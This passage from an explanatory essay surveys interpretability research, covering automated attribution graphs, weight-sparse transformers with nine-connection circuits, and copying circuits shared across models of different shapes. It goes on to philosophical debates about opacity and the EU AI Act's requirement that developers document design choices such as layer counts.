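In 2026, language models took over some of the interpretation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole description of a graph and found groups of features behind a prompt that made a Llama model give harmful advice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to sort features into groups. On two-step questions about capitals, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, but the researchers knew those steps in advance. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text. Automation removes much of the manual work but leaves the graphs' error terms unchanged.

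### Networks with few connections

One can also train a network to be easier to read from the start, instead of building a readable substitute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

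They then looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do a given task, replacing everything else with its average activity. At the same overall loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The circuit that decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark has only nine connections:

1. In the first feed-forward part, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
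2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the "any mark" neuron for its keys, so the last position attends to the opening mark. It uses the "which mark" neuron for its values, so it copies the type.

Researchers can also use a circuit this clear to predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Leo Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

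Wider sparse models with the same number of layers also offered a better trade-off between low loss and small circuits. This fits the earlier account of superposition, since features in a wider model don't have to share dimensions as much.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits the team examined closely took a researcher about a day, and the team chose those three because they seemed simple. The team doesn't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

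Most of the nonzero weights in a sparse model are hard to explain one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single feed-forward weights and had a language model write a rule for when each one mattered. They accepted a rule only if it held on new text. In two sparse models, about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed this test, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models.

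### The same circuit in other shapes

A circuit that appears in models of many shapes can't explain why one of those shapes is special. Copying circuits seem to be this widespread. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training, and most developed induction heads soon after two billion tokens. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that in the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters, previous-token heads appeared at about the same point in training from every random start. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the circuits a model used on different groups of inputs. In every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, heads with the induction pattern were concentrated in the part of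 the circuits that all the groups shared.

Tigges and colleagues also studied a task much like the "Bob" example, in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Models with at least 160 million parameters used broadly the same method. Some heads detected that "John" was repeated, others steered attention away from it, and a last group copied "Mary". The heads in these roles could change even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one copying head lost its function partway through training, but the model kept using the same method. That model also lacked one type of head found in the larger ones, and larger models generally had larger circuits.

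The most detailed comparison is *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026). It gave models sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after bad ones, and then a new sentence to label. The circuit that does the labelling resembles induction. About twenty heads in the middle layers mark each label with the kind of sentence it followed. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence with these marks and copy the matching label.

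The circuit has so many heads because each has little influence. In Qwen3-4B, no head added more than 0.2 nats to the model's preference for the correct label, so a preference of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. When Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all but 189 of the model's 1,152 heads with averages, the preference did not weaken. They did this only at the final position, so the test doesn't cover how the marks get there. An explanation of one output can therefore be nearly complete and still involve far too many parts to describe one by one.

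They found the same method in three models of similar size but different shape:

| Model | Depth | Width | Layers with the copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 21–29 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 2,048 | 21–29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 3,072 | 14–27 |

The widths come from the models' published configurations, and the layer numbers start at zero. Gao and Gao argue that any transformer that does the task must have some parts of the circuit because of how attention works, while training determines which heads are used, how many there are and which layers they are in.

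One model, OLMo-2 1B, never developed the copying heads or learned the task, although a smaller Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the whole circuit. The Qwen model is deeper, with 28 layers to OLMo's 16. Depth might be the reason, but the two models were also trained on different data, so we can't tell from this comparison.

### From a circuit to a layer count

None of this explains why Kimi K3 has 93 layers. Suppose researchers found every step by which K3 produced "Bob", and the longest chain used 12 layers. That would not prove that a model needs 12 layers, because another network might do the same work in parallel or use a shorter method. It also would not mean that the other 81 layers are useless, since they may serve other outputs or reduce errors by averaging. Only a proof like Sanford and colleagues' covers every network of a given shape, and such proofs exist for a few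 exactly defined tasks.

A circuit describes a single network, so it can't by itself explain why 93 layers work better than 80. To study the effect of depth, researchers could train models with the same parameter count and data but different depths, tune each one properly, and look for the same circuits in all of them. If the deeper models answered more questions correctly because they had a circuit that the shallower ones lacked, that circuit would explain part of the benefit of depth. The existing comparisons don't do this. The Pythia models differ in size as well as shape, and Gao and Gao's three models came from different developers and were trained on different data.

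The limited evidence suggests that common methods such as copying appear in networks of almost any reasonable shape. This fits the flat optimum described earlier. It also means that the circuits researchers understand best are the least likely to explain a small difference in loss between two large models.

### How much opacity matters

Philosophers disagree about whether we need to look inside a network. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning from a network is a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, rather than the model's opacity. A network that classifies photographs of skin lesions can help us understand skin disease because doctors have independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected to the disease. A network meant to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces had no such evidence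 behind it, and making it transparent would not have provided any.

Sullivan's argument is about using a network to understand something else. It doesn't apply directly when we ask why a network chose "Bob", because we are trying to understand the network itself. But it does apply to attribution graphs, where we study a fairly readable substitute to understand the original network. The main limit there is how much evidence we have that the substitute works the same way as the original.

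In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They argue that explaining why something happens also requires understanding the network. A doctor may know that the lesion classifier is accurate and that appearance is linked to disease, but still be unable to say what set one lesion apart from another. Sullivan could answer that a rough idea of the relevant features is enough and that we don't need an account of every weight. The quotation-mark circuit gives some support to both sides. Nine connections explain the output and the rest of the weights can be ignored, but researchers had to look inside the network to find them.

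Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, asks instead what people do with the output. Opacity matters chiefly when people treat the output as a claim that needs justification, such as a diagnosis, and much less when it only suggests where to look. In Duede's main example, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from its geometry. It was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, which suggested that the property and the geometry were connected. The mathematicians then used the three geometric quantities that mattered most to form a conjecture, and a proof of that conjecture doesn't depend on how the network worked.

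Engineers usually choose a layer count more by testing than by reasoning about causes. For example, a trial may suggest 93 layers, and the finished model's loss shows whether that choice was acceptable.

Duede may overstate the need for transparency in the other cases. According to the reliabilist view that Doboszewski and Elder discuss, we can be justified in trusting a process that usually gives correct results, even if we don't know how it works. They would accept opaque methods for making images of black holes where other methods provide independent checks. By this standard, GPT-3's score of 86.4 per cent on passages like the "Bob" one is a reason to trust its answer to a similar passage.

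It is hard to know which passages are similar. The bracket-counting model would have looked reliable on a test of short lists, but examining its circuit showed that it would make mistakes on long ones. Testing long lists would have shown this too, but only if someone had thought to do it. This seems the best practical argument for explaining single outputs, because an explanation can show where a good average score will stop being a reliable guide.

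### What developers have to write down

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, but Annex XI, which lists the contents, doesn't require an explanation of any single output. The documentation must include the architecture, the number of parameters, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers must give it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

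The Act doesn't define "rationale" or specify whether depth and width are key design choices. A rationale is ordinarily a reason for choosing something, so "we trained six shapes and this one had the lowest loss" qualifies. It would be odd to demand more, because hardly any developer could give a theoretical reason for a layer count.

But a trial's value as a reason depends on its assumptions, which the annex also calls for. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between getting the same result when an experiment is repeated and reaching the same conclusion when its settings change. A useful record of a comparison of shapes would therefore list the shapes and sizes tried, the learning rates tested for each, the number of random starts, and how far the developer extrapolated to the final model. Fahim and Karim's comparison of 32 and 64 layers would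 count as a rationale for choosing 32, but the record would have to mention that both models used the same learning rate.

Cost and convenience should count as reasons too. Meta could write that 126 layers balanced the load on its processors, and Moonshot could write that no design it tested beat DeepSeek-V3's. A file that listed only 61 layers and a width of 7,168 would describe the architecture without explaining why it was chosen.
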